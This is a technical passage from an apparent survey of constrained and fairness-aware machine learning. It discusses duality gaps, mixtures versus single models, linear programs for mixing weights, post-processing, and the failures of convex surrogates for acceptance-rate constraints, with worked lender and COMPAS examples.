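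Decomposability is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the table. With bounded weights and the usual activations, a network's output changes only gradually with its input, as does that of every function in the convex hull. A splice can jump, so strictly speaking a class of such networks is not decomposable. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias, 2026) describes a more general conflict between the very large class of functions needed for a zero duality gap and the small one needed to learn reliably from a sample.

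Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, avoid part of this problem by requiring only that the models belong to some larger decomposable class and that one of them comes within ν of that class's best solution. They also allow exact equalities, which the earlier theory excluded because no model can satisfy an equality with slack. Their main example is exact demographic parity, but their theorem requires Lipschitz losses, so it does not cover the acceptance rate itself.

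### From nearby functions to nearby constraint values

The Lipschitz constant connects a network to the ideal function it approximates. Suppose a function φ and a model f differ by at most ν on average. For every limit i,

|Eᵢ(ℓᵢ(φ)) − Eᵢ(ℓᵢ(f))| ≤ Eᵢ|ℓᵢ(φ) − ℓᵢ(f)| ≤ M × Eᵢ|φ − f| ≤ Mν.

The constraint values of φ and f therefore differ by at most Mν, and so do their losses.

Chamon and colleagues use this step to bound the duality gap of the network. They lower every cap by Mν and take the best function φ that meets the lowered caps. Some model is within ν of φ, so it meets the original caps, and its loss is at most Mν above that of φ. Lowering the caps raises the lowest loss a function can reach by at most Mν times the sum of the multipliers for the lowered caps. The network's duality gap is therefore at most (1 + Δ)Mν, where Δ is an upper bound on that sum. Randomising can't reduce the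 loss by more than this gap, because the best mixture cannot have a loss below the dual value.

Using a sample instead of the population changes the loss by at most ζ, and changes each constraint value by at most ζ as well. The constraint values enter the Lagrangian multiplied by their multipliers, so the Lagrangian changes by at most (1 + Δ)ζ. Adding the two errors gives the bound in Theorem 1:

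|P* − dual value on the sample| ≤ (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ).

With M = 1, ν = ζ = 0.01 and multipliers that sum to 0.4, as for the lender, the bound is 1.4 × 0.02 = 0.028. If the multipliers are unknown, the earlier margin bound limits their sum to B/ξ, where B is the largest possible loss. With B = 1 and ξ = 0.05, Δ can be as large as 20, which raises the bound to 0.42.

### One compliant minimiser is not enough

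Theorem 1 also states that, at the best multipliers, some model that minimises the sample Lagrangian exceeds no limit by more than ζ on the population. However, training may return a different minimiser. For the lender, both A and B minimise the Lagrangian at a multiplier of 0.4, but only B complies, and A exceeds the limit by 15 points.

Even the compliant minimiser can have a loss well above the dual value. B's error is 0.18 and the dual value is 0.16. The gap of 0.02 is the multiplier, 0.4, times B's unused room, 0.05. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026), which studies limits that must hold for every case instead of on average, adds a term of this kind to its guarantee for non-convex models.

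The proof that a compliant minimiser exists has a gap when there are two or more limits. If the best multipliers are all positive, some weighted average of the minimisers' violations at those multipliers is zero for every limit, counting room to spare as a negative violation. The proof by Chamon and colleagues sets negative violations to zero before averaging, so the average can be zero only if some minimiser violates nothing. But room to spare affects the Lagrangian. At a multiplier of 0.8, only B minimises the lender's Lagrangian, and the minimum value falls by 0.05 per unit increase in the multiplier, whereas the proof's formula gives no change.

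Without that step, the conclusion can fail. Suppose model C exceeds limit 1 by 10 points and meets limit 2 with 10 points to spare, while D does the opposite, and both have a loss of 0.10. A third model meets both limits with 5 points to spare but has a loss of 0.30. Setting both multipliers to 1 is optimal and gives C and D a Lagrangian of 0.10 and the third model 0.20, so every minimiser violates a limit. In a decomposable class, a half-and-half splice of C and D would also be a minimiser and meet both limits. A network may only approximate that splice, so the bound on its violation should include an approximation error as well as ζ. *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* (Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro, 2024) uses the formula without the clipping and points out that minimisers can be infeasible.

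### The algorithm returns to a random draw

Chamon and colleagues' algorithm starts with all multipliers at zero. In each round, it trains a model whose Lagrangian on the sample is within ρ of the minimum, and measures how much the model exceeds each limit. It then adds η times each excess to the corresponding multiplier, and resets any negative multiplier to zero.

Theorem 2 shows that the Lagrangian of a last model and its multipliers approximates P*. It does not show that this model is nearly feasible or has a low loss, as Chamon and colleagues state plainly. For a guarantee on both, they turn to the uniform mixture of iterates, which the flexible model was meant to make unnecessary. In Theorem 3, this mixture's expected value on each limit after T rounds is at most

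cᵢ + ζ + 2C/(ηT),

where C is a constant that depends on the margin. Its expected loss is at most P* + ρ + (2 + Δ)(Mν + ζ).

Each limit has a multiplier that starts at zero. Every round adds η times the violation to it, and any reset only raises it, so it is always at least η times the sum of the violations so far. After T rounds, the average violation is therefore at most the final multiplier divided by ηT. For the lender with η = 1, the multiplier never exceeds 0.55, so the average violation after 100 rounds is at most 0.0055. Only the bound on the loss needs a Lipschitz constant, a rich class and non-atomic data, so the bound on violations also holds for real rates.

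In general the guarantee requires a lot of computation. With four limits, losses between 0 and 1, ξ = 0.05 and ζ = 0.01, the theorem requires η to be at most 0.005, and C can be about 20. Reducing the last term for the limits to one point would then take about 800,000 rounds, each of which trains a whole network. Chamon and colleagues instead update the multipliers once per pass through the data, and acknowledge that their convergence guarantees do not cover this. In a test on image recognition with a cap on the loss for deliberately distorted images, the multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended below 0.5. The resulting network was more accurate on clean images than one trained only on distorted images, and far more robust than one trained normally.

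Later users have also kept a single model. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*, applied Theorem 3 to predicting who votes in Florida, when only 1% of the records included the voter's race. They note that, without stronger assumptions, the theorem guarantees fairness only on average over the iterates. They nevertheless used a single iterate, the one with the lowest training loss among those that met the constraints in training. They tried three measures of fairness with four limits each, and the average disparity on test data over ten trials was within the limit in all 12 cases. Of three competing methods, one stayed within the limit in one case and the other two in none. The result supports choosing a good iterate, but the models were logistic regressions, so it provides little evidence that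 a single model worked because it was flexible.

### Steeper sigmoids loosen the bound

The Mν step fails for a rate of yes-or-no decisions because such a rate has no Lipschitz constant. When Chamon and colleagues train the model, they replace each decision with a sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−ks)), where s is the score's distance above the threshold and k sets the steepness. They still count the actual decisions when they update the multipliers, as Cotter and colleagues do in their proxy method.

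They then bound how far this model can be from the lowest Lagrangian with real rates. This requires the strong assumption that, whatever the multipliers, every training example has a score at least τ away from the threshold. The excess is at most 2‖λ‖/(1 + e^(kτ)), where ‖λ‖ is the sum of the multipliers. A large k makes this term tiny but also increases Mν, because the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is k/4. The table uses τ = 0.1 and ν = 0.01.

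| Steepness k | Distance between sigmoid and decision at τ | Lipschitz constant | Mν |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.31 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 400 | practically 0 | 100 | 1.00 |

A steeper sigmoid follows the real rate more closely, but it loosens the theorem's bound until it guarantees almost nothing. At k = 100, the theorem applies only if some model meets every limit with more than 25 points to spare. A richer network would help by reducing ν, but it generally needs more data to keep ζ small.

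A margin around the ideal function could replace the Lipschitz constant. If every score of φ is at least τ from the threshold, a model within ν of φ on average can decide differently for at most a share ν/τ of people. With τ = 0.1 and ν = 0.01, that bound is 10%. The assumption in Chamon and colleagues does not provide this margin, because it concerns the trained models' scores on the sample, not the scores of φ.

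One test of the method used the COMPAS data, a logistic classifier and k = 8. The constraints required the classifier to predict reoffending in each of four racial groups at a rate at most 1 percentage point above the overall rate. Without constraints, it predicted reoffending for 52.2% of black defendants, 24.1% of white defendants and 38.4% of defendants overall. With constraints, accuracy hardly changed, the rate for black defendants was 1.5 points above the overall rate of 38.9%, and the rate for white defendants was 39.8%.

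The remaining excess over the limit is only half a point on test data, a good result, but the theory explains little of it. A logistic classifier is too rigid for the splicing argument, and at k = 8 the bound on the excess Lagrangian is at least 0.036 per unit of multiplier, even if every predicted probability is 0 or 1. Chamon and colleagues report the same results for a network with one layer.

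### How far a single iterate can miss

Elenter and colleagues wanted to explain why the last iterate often works well in practice, but they first showed how unreliable it can be. They trained a model on COMPAS with constraints requiring its predictions to change little when a defendant's recorded gender or race changed. After accuracy had settled, the model violated at least one constraint in 85% of the iterations shown. All but one of the constraints were violated in 30% to 45% of them. Stopping at an arbitrary point would therefore usually have produced a model that violated a constraint, though these figures do not show by how much.

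Their Proposition 3.1 bounds the size of the miss. Let φ* be the best function that meets the limits, and let f be any model that minimises the Lagrangian at the model class's best multipliers λ. Then

Σ (constraint i at f − constraint i at φ*)² ≤ 2βMν(1 + ‖λ‖)(1 + √(β/μ))².

The result holds for whichever minimiser training returns. Since φ* meets the limits, f can violate a limit by at most the square root of the right-hand side. The constants β and μ bound the curvature of the dual function, which gives the lowest value of the Lagrangian over the ideal functions at each multiplier. The dual function's slope must change by at least μ and at most β per unit of multiplier.

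With β = μ = M = 1, ν = 0.01 and ‖λ‖ = 1, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.01 × 2 × 4 = 0.16. The violation is at most the square root of this, 0.4, or 40 percentage points if the constraint is a rate. Because of the square root, reducing the bound to one point would require ν to be 1,600 times smaller, about 0.000006. Elenter and colleagues also derive β and μ from properties of the losses. With one constraint and all of those properties set to 1, the bound rises to 0.6.

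The assumptions are stricter than in Theorem 1. All losses must be convex in the model's output, which excludes rates and sigmoids. The main loss must be strongly convex, meaning it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Some function must also meet the limits by a wider margin than any of the minimisers does.

Strong convexity leaves only one best function at each multiplier, so the dual function has no kinks. The lender's dual function has a kink at a multiplier of 0.4, where the best model switches from A to B and the slope drops from 0.15 to −0.05. No finite β allows such a drop, so the proposition excludes the situation in which the lender needed a mixture.

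A second result applies to the iterate whose multipliers give the highest dual value, and adds terms for the step size and for imperfect training. Cotter et al. and Elzayn et al. instead choose an iterate by its measured loss and constraint violations.

Elenter and colleagues trained a two-layer network on COMPAS and compared the last iterate with a random draw from the iterates. Both were slightly less accurate than an unconstrained network and less sensitive to gender and race. The last iterate's violations were never far from those of the random draw. They then varied the model's capacity by compressing the input to fewer dimensions. The largest violation fell by up to a factor of ten as capacity increased, which fits the theory. But compression also removes information about the defendants, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a richer network. The constraints were also smooth,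 whereas Cotter and colleagues constrained real rates on the same data and found large oscillations.

### When the dual function has a kink

Recent guarantees for single models rely on some form of convexity or smoothness. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2026) proves that the error of the last iterate shrinks as T^−¼ if the number of steps T is fixed in advance, and as T^−⅕ otherwise. The problem must be convex in the learner's parameters, which excludes neural networks. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026), which covers sequences of decisions, adds a regularising term that makes the dual function smooth. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026), which trains a model to predict the multipliers for individual examples, uses strong convexity to ensure a unique minimiser.

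Rahimi and colleagues study the problem without convexity, using kernel models (weighted sums of similarity functions) that become more complex as the sample grows. The tolerance ε₀ on the optimal value then disappears, so enough data can bring the estimate as close to the true value as desired. However, they prove that no fixed number of examples is enough for every population. They argue that earlier guarantees have the same limitation, even if stated for all populations, because they require a margin that only some populations satisfy.

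Guaranteeing that a model meets the constraints is harder than guaranteeing the optimal value. Without convexity, the dual problem determines only an average of the constraint values of several near-best models, which is why Agarwal and colleagues and Cotter and colleagues return mixtures. Rahimi and colleagues measure how far this average can be from the constraint values of a single optimal model. If the dual function is differentiable at the best multipliers, the distance is zero and a single model is enough, provided that the models trained on samples converge to optimal ones. Otherwise, a violation of up to that distance can remain, however much data the learner has. The distance depends on the problem, so choosing a different model does not remove it.

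## Train the models first, then choose only the mixing weights

The training games usually end with a mixture of hundreds or thousands of models, which few organisations would want to store and test. Cotter and colleagues get a much smaller mixture by using training only to produce a list of candidate models, then solving a small convex problem to find the best probabilities for using them that meet the constraints. This second step needs no gradients, surrogates or oracle, because each model's error and rates have already been measured and are fixed numbers in the problem.

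### A linear program for the weights

Suppose the list has T models. Let eₜ be the error of model t, and let gᵢₜ be the amount by which it exceeds limit i, which is negative if the model has room to spare. The program chooses weights p₁, …, p_T to

minimise Σ pₜeₜ, subject to Σ pₜgᵢₜ ≤ ε for every limit i, Σ pₜ = 1, and pₜ ≥ 0 for every t.

The constant ε is the largest constraint violation allowed. If ε is at least the violation of the uniform mixture of iterates, that mixture is feasible, so the program's solution has no more error than the uniform mixture on the same data. Cotter and colleagues note that setting ε to the violation allowed by the training theorem extends the theorem's guarantees to the new mixture. In practice, they search for the smallest ε for which some set of weights satisfies the constraints.

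Suppose the lender trains a third model, C, with 14% error and a gap of 8 points. The limit is still 5 points. The last column gives each model's Lagrangian at a multiplier of 0.5.

| Model | Error | Gap | Error + 0.5 × (gap − 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 20 points | 17.5 |
| B | 18% | 0 points | 15.5 |
| C | 14% | 8 points | 15.5 |

The best mixture of A and B had 16% error. Drawing C with probability 0.625 and B otherwise gives a gap of 0.625 × 8 = 5 points and an error of 0.625 × 14 + 0.375 × 18 = 15.5%. No other feasible mixture does as well, because a feasible mixture's error is at least its Lagrangian, which is at least 15.5 and rises with any weight on A. A therefore gets no weight, even though it is the most accurate model. If the limit were 10 points, the best mixture would use A with probability ⅙ and C with probability ⅚, for 13.3% error.

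### Why m + 1 models are enough

The linear program shows why m limits never require more than m + 1 models, however long the list is.

The allowed weights form a flat-sided shape in T dimensions, and a linear objective always reaches its minimum at one of the shape's vertices (corners). At a vertex, at least T independent constraints hold with equality. One is that the weights add up to 1, and at most m are limits on rates. At least T − m − 1 must therefore have the form pₜ = 0, so at most m + 1 weights are above zero. For the lender, T is 3, and the three equalities are that the weights add up to 1, the gap is 5 points, and A has zero weight.

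Only constraints whose limits the mixture exactly reaches count towards m. Capping the gap between two groups at 5 points in either direction takes two constraints, but the mixture can reach only one of those limits at a time, so two models are still enough.

The number of models can be lower still. In the Adult experiment with four limits, the program cut 100 models to three. In another test, Cotter and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits in four differently corrupted versions of a data set, aiming to minimise the worst of the four losses. They saved 100 models during training, and the program put all the weight on one, in effect finding the best moment to stop training. That model's test error was between 1.62% and 1.67% on the four versions, compared with 1.96% to 2.15% for the uniform mixture.

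The program can only use models that are on the list, and a careless choice of training runs can leave out a useful one. C has the lowest Lagrangian of the three only at multipliers between ⅓ and ½, so a lender that trained at multipliers of 0.1 and 1 would get A and B but miss C. The program's own multiplier is a good value for the next training run. With only A and B on the list, it is 0.4. At that value C has a Lagrangian of 15.2, compared with 16 for A and B, so one more training run there would find C.

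### Random decisions from one finished classifier

Post-processing applies the same idea to a single trained classifier. Suppose the lender has only model A, which accepts 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2. If the lender confirms a random 70% of A's acceptances in group 1 and refuses the rest, the acceptance rates become 35% and 30%, which meets the limit. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed a method of this kind. It sets a probability of accepting for each group and each of the classifier's two answers. Two groups therefore need four probabilities, and a linear program finds the best ones that satisfy equalised odds.

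In *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025) let the probabilities depend on x, everything the system sees about a case. Their rule gives answer a with probability π(a | x). The expected error and the constraints are linear in these probabilities. The constraints can require demographic parity or equalised odds, or limit how often the system declines to answer or departs from an older model.

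As in the method of Agarwal and colleagues, fixed multipliers λⱼ give each possible answer to a case a price,

price(x, a) = ℓ(x, a) + Σ λⱼcⱼ(x, a),

where ℓ(x, a) is the expected loss from that answer and cⱼ(x, a) is its contribution to constraint j. The best rule always gives the cheapest answer and randomises only between answers that tie. The ties can matter. Chzhen and colleagues note that an earlier theorem gives an optimal rule with no randomness at all, which cannot hold in general for discrete data, because Neyman and Pearson's test must sometimes randomise there.

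Searching for the multipliers is awkward because a tiny change in them can flip many answers at once, which produces the kinks described in the previous section. Chzhen and colleagues remove the kinks by adding (1/β) Σ π log π to the loss, an entropy term that slightly favours random answers. The best rule then has an explicit form:

π(a | x) is proportional to exp(−β × price(x, a)).

With β = 100 and two answers whose scores differ by 0.02, the rule gives the one with the worse score 12% of the time. If the scores differ by 0.10, it does so about once in 22,000 cases. At the best multipliers, the smoothed rule still meets every limit, and its error is at most log(number of answers)/β above the lowest possible. For two answers and β = 100, this bound is 0.7 percentage points.

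The multipliers come from the dual problem, which is to minimise the average over cases of

(1/β) log Σₐ exp(−β × price(x, a)).

This function is convex and smooth, and its slope in the direction of λⱼ is minus the rule's value on constraint j. If a search stops where the slopes are nearly zero, the rule nearly meets its limits. A multiplier of zero may also have a positive slope, which means the rule is strictly within that limit. Each set of multipliers now defines exactly one rule, so there is no need to average over training rounds.

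### What the finite-sample bounds contain

Chzhen and colleagues use two batches of data. Labelled examples serve to estimate the losses ℓ and the constraint costs cⱼ, and T further examples without labels serve to find the multipliers. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, the expected violation of all the constraints together is at most of the order of

Δ + σ/√T,

where Δ is the error in the estimated constraint costs and σ is their typical size. The excess over the lowest feasible error has four parts:

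- a term that shrinks as 1/√T and grows with the multipliers;
- twice the error in the estimated losses;
- Δ times the size of the multipliers;
- 2 log(number of answers)/β, the price of smoothing.

The paper sets β to T/(8 log₂ T). When T = 10,000, β is about 94 and the smoothing term for two answers is 1.5 points.

The theorem requires no oracle and assumes little about the data beyond a margin. It leaves some constants unspecified, so it shows how fast the violation shrinks but does not give a numerical bound on it. The result also depends on the quality of the classifier's original probability estimates, and even a perfect choice of multipliers cannot make up for poor ones.

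### Mixtures that hold their acceptance rate steady

*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* returns to a list of models, with a different constraint. If a model accepts a share r₀ of group 0 and r₁ of group 1, its overall acceptance rate in a population where group 1 has share s is

rate(s) = r₀ + s(r₁ − r₀).

The rate stays the same for every s exactly when the gap is zero. The method therefore picks a target rate t and a range of values for s, and requires the average of (rate(s) − t)² to be at most δ. This average splits into two parts:

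gap² × variance of s + (average rate − t)².

The first part limits unfairness and the second keeps the acceptance rate near the target. Suppose the target is 40% and s is spread evenly between 10% and 90%, which gives s a standard deviation of 0.23. Models A and B both have an average rate of 40%, so only the first part matters for their mixtures. The lender's 5-point limit then corresponds to √δ = 0.05 × 0.23, or about 1.15 points.

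For each value of s, the mixture's rate is linear in the weights. The deviations from the target at many values of s form a vector, and the constraint limits the length of that vector. A problem with a linear objective and constraints of this kind is a second-order cone program, a convex problem that standard solvers handle quickly.

Such a program may have no solution. If the lender's target were 45%, every mixture of A and B would miss it by at least 5 points, and no weights could bring √δ down to 1.15. Ordinary fair training can always fall back on a model that treats everyone alike, which has no gap, but a mixture of trained models generally cannot reproduce such a model. Adding two constant predictors to the list, one that accepts everyone and one that refuses everyone, solves this problem. Giving them weights t and 1 − t produces a rate of exactly t in both groups, so some mixture is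 always feasible. The lender could do better than using the constants alone by using B with probability 11/12 and accepting everyone otherwise, which also gives both groups a rate of 45%. But the constants' decisions don't depend on the applicant, so the more weight they carry, the more the overall decision resembles a lottery.

This mixture averages the models' predictions, which are numbers between 0 and 1, whereas the lender's mixture draws one model at random. The constraint applies to the mean prediction, which equals the acceptance rate only if the system accepts each person with the predicted probability. The program also minimises the weighted average of the models' losses, which is an upper bound on the loss of the averaged prediction. Suppose two equally weighted models predict 0.4 and 1.0 for someone who repays. Their squared losses average 0.18, but the averaged prediction of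 0.7 has a loss of 0.09. The program can therefore choose weights whose averaged prediction has a higher loss than other weights would give.

In experiments, the list held the two constants, 30 logistic regressions, each trained on data reweighted to a different group share, and, in most settings, 20 regressions trained on data with some labels flipped. On COMPAS, the mixtures had a better trade-off between accuracy and unfairness than the methods of Agarwal and colleagues and of Chzhen and colleagues, for both demographic parity and equal opportunity. On Adult, the accuracies of all the methods were within half a point of each other for equal opportunity, but for demographic parity the mixtures lost more accuracy than the others at low levels of unfairness. The extra requirement to stay near a target rate and the indirect objective are both plausible reasons for this larger loss.

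### When no weights can comply

A mixture averages its models' signed gaps, so if every model on the list favours group 1 by at least 8 points, the mixture does too. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) conclude in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking* that a useful list needs models with opposite biases. With several constraints, a suitable pair of models for each is not enough, because one set of weights has to satisfy them all. A small convex program can check whether such weights exist before anyone relies on the list.

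The paper studies systems that rank job offers or films, where adding constants does not solve the problem because every ranking must put something at the top, which benefits the users who wanted it. A random order has little bias, but it serves everyone badly and so misses any reasonable target for usefulness.

Their simulated job platform shows how a poor list limits the program. The historical records left out some of women's interest in managerial jobs and some of men's interest in administrative ones. The list had a random ranking, an ordinary ranker and five rankers trained with different weights on the two groups, but reweighting could not restore the missing interests. The program closed the gaps only by moving towards the random ranking, which made the results worse for both groups. When the targets required at least 90% of the ordinary ranker's usefulness in each job category, the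 program chose a single ranker and left the gaps largely in place.

For a test on film ratings, Taturyan and colleagues expanded the list to 19 rankings. On all ten random splits of the data, some mixture could then keep 90% of the original usefulness in every genre while staying within the permitted deviation. A 95% requirement could be met on nine splits, and a 100% requirement on six. Training the list took about two minutes, and computing each new set of weights then took less than 10 milliseconds. Two competing methods had to retrain for every new setting, which took about 2 minutes for one and 38 minutes for the other. With the faster method, an organisation can more easily see how much usefulness it would lose at each level of fairness before choosing one.

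### Rules that need to know the person's group

The mixing weights are the same for everyone, so the lender can choose randomly between B and C without knowing anyone's group, if neither model uses that information. The method of Hardt and colleagues requires knowing each person's group because it applies different probabilities to different groups.

Chzhen and colleagues cover both known and estimated group membership. Under demographic parity, accepting an applicant adds τ/p − 1 to the amount by which a group's acceptance rate exceeds the overall rate, where p is the group's share of the population and τ is the probability that the applicant belongs to it. For a group that makes up half the population, a known member adds 1 and a known non-member subtracts 1. If the system estimates an 80% probability of membership from other features, the applicant adds 0.6.

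When membership is known, only p has to be estimated, which is easy, and Δ adds almost nothing to the bound on the violation. When membership is unknown, Δ includes any error in τ, and more unlabelled data will not remove that error. Estimating τ can take a lot of labelled data. For a function of eight features with two orders of smoothness, the guaranteed error with n labelled examples shrinks as n^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many.

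## How much is lost when a surrogate stands in for the real rate

A linear program can choose mixing weights using real rates, but training the models by gradient descent still requires a surrogate. A surrogate that is too strict excludes models that meet the real limit, which lowers accuracy, while one that is too loose admits models that break it. The same surrogate can make both errors. Zhang and colleagues' linear surrogate wrongly excluded a classifier with no acceptance gap, and they also draw a data set on which the surrogate gap is zero but the real gap is 25 points.

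### A compliant model that fails the hinge

Suppose a model may accept at most 20% of cases. It gives two cases out of ten a score of 1 and the other eight a score of −1, so it accepts two and meets the cap exactly. The hinge max(0, 1 + s), where s is the score, is 2 for each accepted case and 0 for each refused one. Its average is 0.4, twice the cap, so a learner that applies the cap to the hinge average instead of the real rate cannot use this model.

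The constraint penalises the model for how confidently it accepts two cases, not for its decisions. Lowering all ten scores by 1 leaves every decision the same, since a score of 0 still counts as an acceptance, but brings the average hinge down to exactly 0.2.

This conflicts with the learner's other goal, which is to minimise its loss. Suppose the two accepted cases are the only true positives, and the loss is the standard hinge loss, which is max(0, 1 − s) for a positive case and max(0, 1 + s) for a negative one. The excluded model has a loss of zero. Under the constraint, the scores of the two positives can add up to at most zero, so their combined loss is at least 2. Scores of 0 and 0 reach that minimum, as do 0.5 and −0.5, or 1 and −1, but only the first pair accepts both cases. With any of the others, the model accepts 10% of cases when it could accept 20%, and misses half the positives.

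### No model passes in both directions

The two hinge bounds on an acceptance gap cannot both be below 100 percentage points (see the section on convex surrogates). The table gives these bounds in the form Zhang and colleagues use, where max(0, 1 + s) bounds the real decision from above and min(1, s) bounds it from below.

| Score s | −3 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
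| Upper bound on the decision | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Lower bound on the decision | −3 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each surrogate gap is one group's average upper bound minus the other group's average lower bound. The upper bound exceeds the lower bound by at least 1 at every score, so the gaps in the two directions add up to at least 2.

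Raising the tolerance until a solution exists takes the surrogate from too strict to too loose, with no useful setting in between. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, the two surrogate gaps are 1 + d and 1 − d, where d is the difference between the groups' mean scores. A tolerance of 1.05 then only requires d to be between −0.05 and 0.05. This is the covariance constraint, which allows large gaps in acceptance rates.

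A limit in one direction has solutions, but they require a large gap between the groups' mean scores. To guarantee that group 1 is ahead by no more than 5 points, the lender needs 1 + d ≤ 0.05, so group 2's mean score must be at least 0.95 higher than group 1's. That is almost half the range from −1 to 1.

Theorems that assume a margin on the surrogate therefore don't apply to two-sided parity with these bounds. Besides the proxy method's guarantee on the loss, this affects the four-step proof and the violation bound of Narasimhan and colleagues. Training still runs, however. If the multipliers can add up to at most R and both players use the surrogate, the constraint player's best reply is to put all of R on the larger gap, so the learner in effect minimises

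loss + R × |d| + a constant

as long as the scores stay between −1 and 1. This is an ordinary penalty on the difference in mean scores, and it can give a reasonable model even though the theorem is void.

Whether a published experiment has this problem depends on the exact functions in its constraints. Lin and Zhang's surrogate on COMPAS, max(0, 0.5 + s), avoids the problem because it is only ½ at the threshold. Zhang and colleagues used the hinge pair, but their conversion from surrogate to real gap lowers the minimum tolerance from 1 to G, the largest gap that any classifier could produce on the data. With sex as the protected attribute, they measured G as 0.967 on Adult and 0.516 on the Dutch census. Equal tolerances in the two directions would have to be at least 96.7 and 51.6 points, while four ordinary unconstrained classifiers had gaps of only 32 to 45 points on Adult and 14 to 19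 on the Dutch data. Their constrained classifiers reached smaller gaps than two methods from Zafar and colleagues, but they did so by adjusting the tolerances, and the guarantee cannot explain the result.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, checked the same bounds on a toy data set with two groups. They found no solution for any equal tolerance up to 1.13. The real gap can never exceed 1, so every tolerance that had a solution would allow any classifier if applied to the real gap.

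### Loose surrogates and flexible models

The most common loose surrogate replaces the decision with the score itself, as the covariance constraint does. Lohaus and colleagues point out that such a constraint ignores the model's intercept, the constant the model adds to every score. Changing the intercept moves both groups' mean scores equally, so the difference between the means stays the same, but the acceptance gap can change greatly. The table starts from the earlier example, with scores of 3, −1, −1 and −1 in group 1 and 1, 1, 1 and −3 in group 2.

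| Added to every score | Difference in mean scores | Group 1 accepted | Group 2 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 75% |

All three models satisfy the constraint perfectly, although the first and third favour group 1 by 25 points and the second favours group 2 by 50.

The problem gets worse as models become more flexible. Suppose each group has 100 people and group 1's mean score is 0.2 higher. A flexible model can close that difference by raising the score of one person in group 2, whom it already accepts, from 1 to 21. No decision changes, and if that person is a true positive, their hinge loss stays at zero. A simple model cannot single people out like this. Lohaus and colleagues saw the effect with a kernel classifier trained on 1,000 points from Adult, varying both the fairness tolerance and the complexity penalty. When the penalty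 was small, the tolerance had no influence on the acceptance gap in the test data. Tightening the tolerance helped only when the penalty was larger.

This complicates the argument that a rich enough model makes a mixture unnecessary. A richer model reduces the approximation error in those theorems, but it also gives the learner more ways to satisfy a loose surrogate without changing any decisions.

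According to Donini and colleagues, the linear surrogate is reliable when the average difference between a model's scores and its decisions, coded as 1 and −1, is small in each group. Lohaus and colleagues reply that this condition is not convex, so training does not enforce it, and one can check it only on a finished model. At that point, counting the model's decisions directly is just as easy.

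SearchFair, the method of Lohaus and colleagues, uses a surrogate only to guide training. It first trains without a fairness term to see which group comes out ahead, then adds the hinge bound for that direction to the objective with a weight λ. Using only one of the two bounds avoids the impossible pair. SearchFair then measures the real gap and halves the interval for λ ten times to find where the gap crosses zero. Lohaus and colleagues prove that the real gap on the population changes continuously with λ if the objective is strongly convex, almost nobody has a score of exactly zero, and some technical conditions hold. So if the gap is positive at one λ and negative at another, some λ in between gives a perfectly fair single model. There was no such intermediate model between the lender's models A and B. The theorem does not guarantee that the fair model is accurate, and searching over λ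 alone can close only one gap.

The experiments compared SearchFair with the two linear surrogates, the method of Cotter and colleagues, unconstrained training and a constant classifier. On six data sets, SearchFair's gaps were always close to zero, and only the method of Cotter and colleagues matched it. On Adult and the Dutch census, the linear surrogates worked reasonably well with a linear model but usually failed with a more complex kernel. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, they barely reduced the gap with either. Both successful methods measure real decisions during training. On Adult, though, every method that achieved perfect demographic parity ended up close to the constant classifier.

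### The tightest convex version of the constraint is empty of content

*Fair and Accurate Regression* (Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk, 2024) shows that a convex surrogate can do little better than the score itself if it has to admit every compliant model. The paper starts from an exact formulation with a variable z for each person, which is 1 if the person's score is above the threshold and 0 if it is not. Parity is then a linear constraint on the z's. The standard way to make the problem convex is to let each z take any value from 0 to 1. But setting z = ½ for everyone then satisfies parity exactly, whatever the scores are, so the model trained with no regard for fairness passes.

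Tightening the link between scores and z's cannot fix this. If the threshold is 0, a score of 5 with z = 0 should be impossible. But averaging a case with score 0 and z = 0, weighted 99%, and a case with score 500 and z = 1, weighted 1%, gives a score of 5 and a z of 0.01. A convex set must include all such averages, and giving less weight to a case with a higher score can keep the average score at 5 while bringing z as close to 0 as desired. Deza and colleagues prove that, with a single threshold, the smallest closed convex set containing all the valid pairs allows every score with every z from 0 to 1.

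Adding each person's loss to the set gives a useful relaxation, because a score of 500 usually has an enormous loss. Branch and bound can also solve the exact problem, by splitting it into cases and discarding those that cannot contain the best solution. This works for problems of moderate size, but the problem is NP-hard even with one threshold and no loss to minimise, so no efficient method is likely to solve every instance.

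### Steep, bounded surrogates

The other option is to give up convexity and use a surrogate that levels off at 0 and 1, which can follow the real decision closely in both directions. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, tested a sigmoid and a "smoothed step" (a ramp from 0 to 1 with rounded corners). They trained a network with two hidden layers on Adult and a linear model on the law school data. The constraint required the lower of the two groups' acceptance rates to be at least a fraction δ of the higher, as in the four-fifths rule.

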